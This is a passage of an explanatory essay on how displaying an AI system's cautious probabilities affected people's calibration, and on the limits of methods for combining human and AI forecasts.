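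The AI system was right about 94% of the time, and the researchers displayed its predictions in three ways. One group saw its original probabilities, which were cautious because the system was trained on human judgments. Another saw corrected probabilities that matched its real accuracy and so were usually close to 0% or 100%. The last group saw only the system's answers.

Only the people who had seen the AI's original, overly cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error on a standard measure fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups hardly changed. This group was still overconfident, but much less so. According to a curve fitted to their answers (ignoring a small overall bias), events they called 90% likely happened roughly 65% of the time before they saw the AI's predictions and about 77% of the time afterwards.

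The worse-calibrated display may have improved people's calibration more because a well-calibrated AI system that is nearly always right should nearly always be very confident, so its probabilities tell a novice little more than its answers do. A novice who copies that confidence without the AI's skill will be overconfident. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites an earlier experiment in which working with AI shifted people's confidence in themselves towards the AI's confidence, which worsened calibration for most of those who were already overconfident.

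The experiment may only have taught people to be less sure of everything. Classification accuracy improved by about the same small amount in all three groups, so there is little sign that the cautious display taught people which images were difficult. Kelly and Mandel's course had the same limitation, and underconfident people might have become worse calibrated. The final test also came straight after practice on the same task and involved probabilities rather than ranges. An AI system that displays wide ranges for benchmark scores might teach evaluators to widen theirs, but this experiment can't establish that.

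Combining a person's judgment with an AI system's can also lose information about the person's confidence. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, proved that two common methods preserve the AI's calibration but not the person's. The methods use the AI's full set of probabilities but only the person's chosen answer. If an auditor says "safe", the combined result is the same whether the auditor was 55% or 99% sure. An organisation can avoid this particular loss by asking the auditor for a probability.

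Another option is to assign each case to either the person or the AI system. This requires knowing where each is more reliable, which Nalisnick and colleagues show is impossible when the person relies on information the assigning system can't see. They also cite a proof that no non-trivial fixed rule for combining calibrated forecasts can guarantee a result at least as good as the worse forecaster's. An organisation that uses both should therefore have people record their own ranges before they see the AI's, so that it can later check whether the combination was better than either alone.
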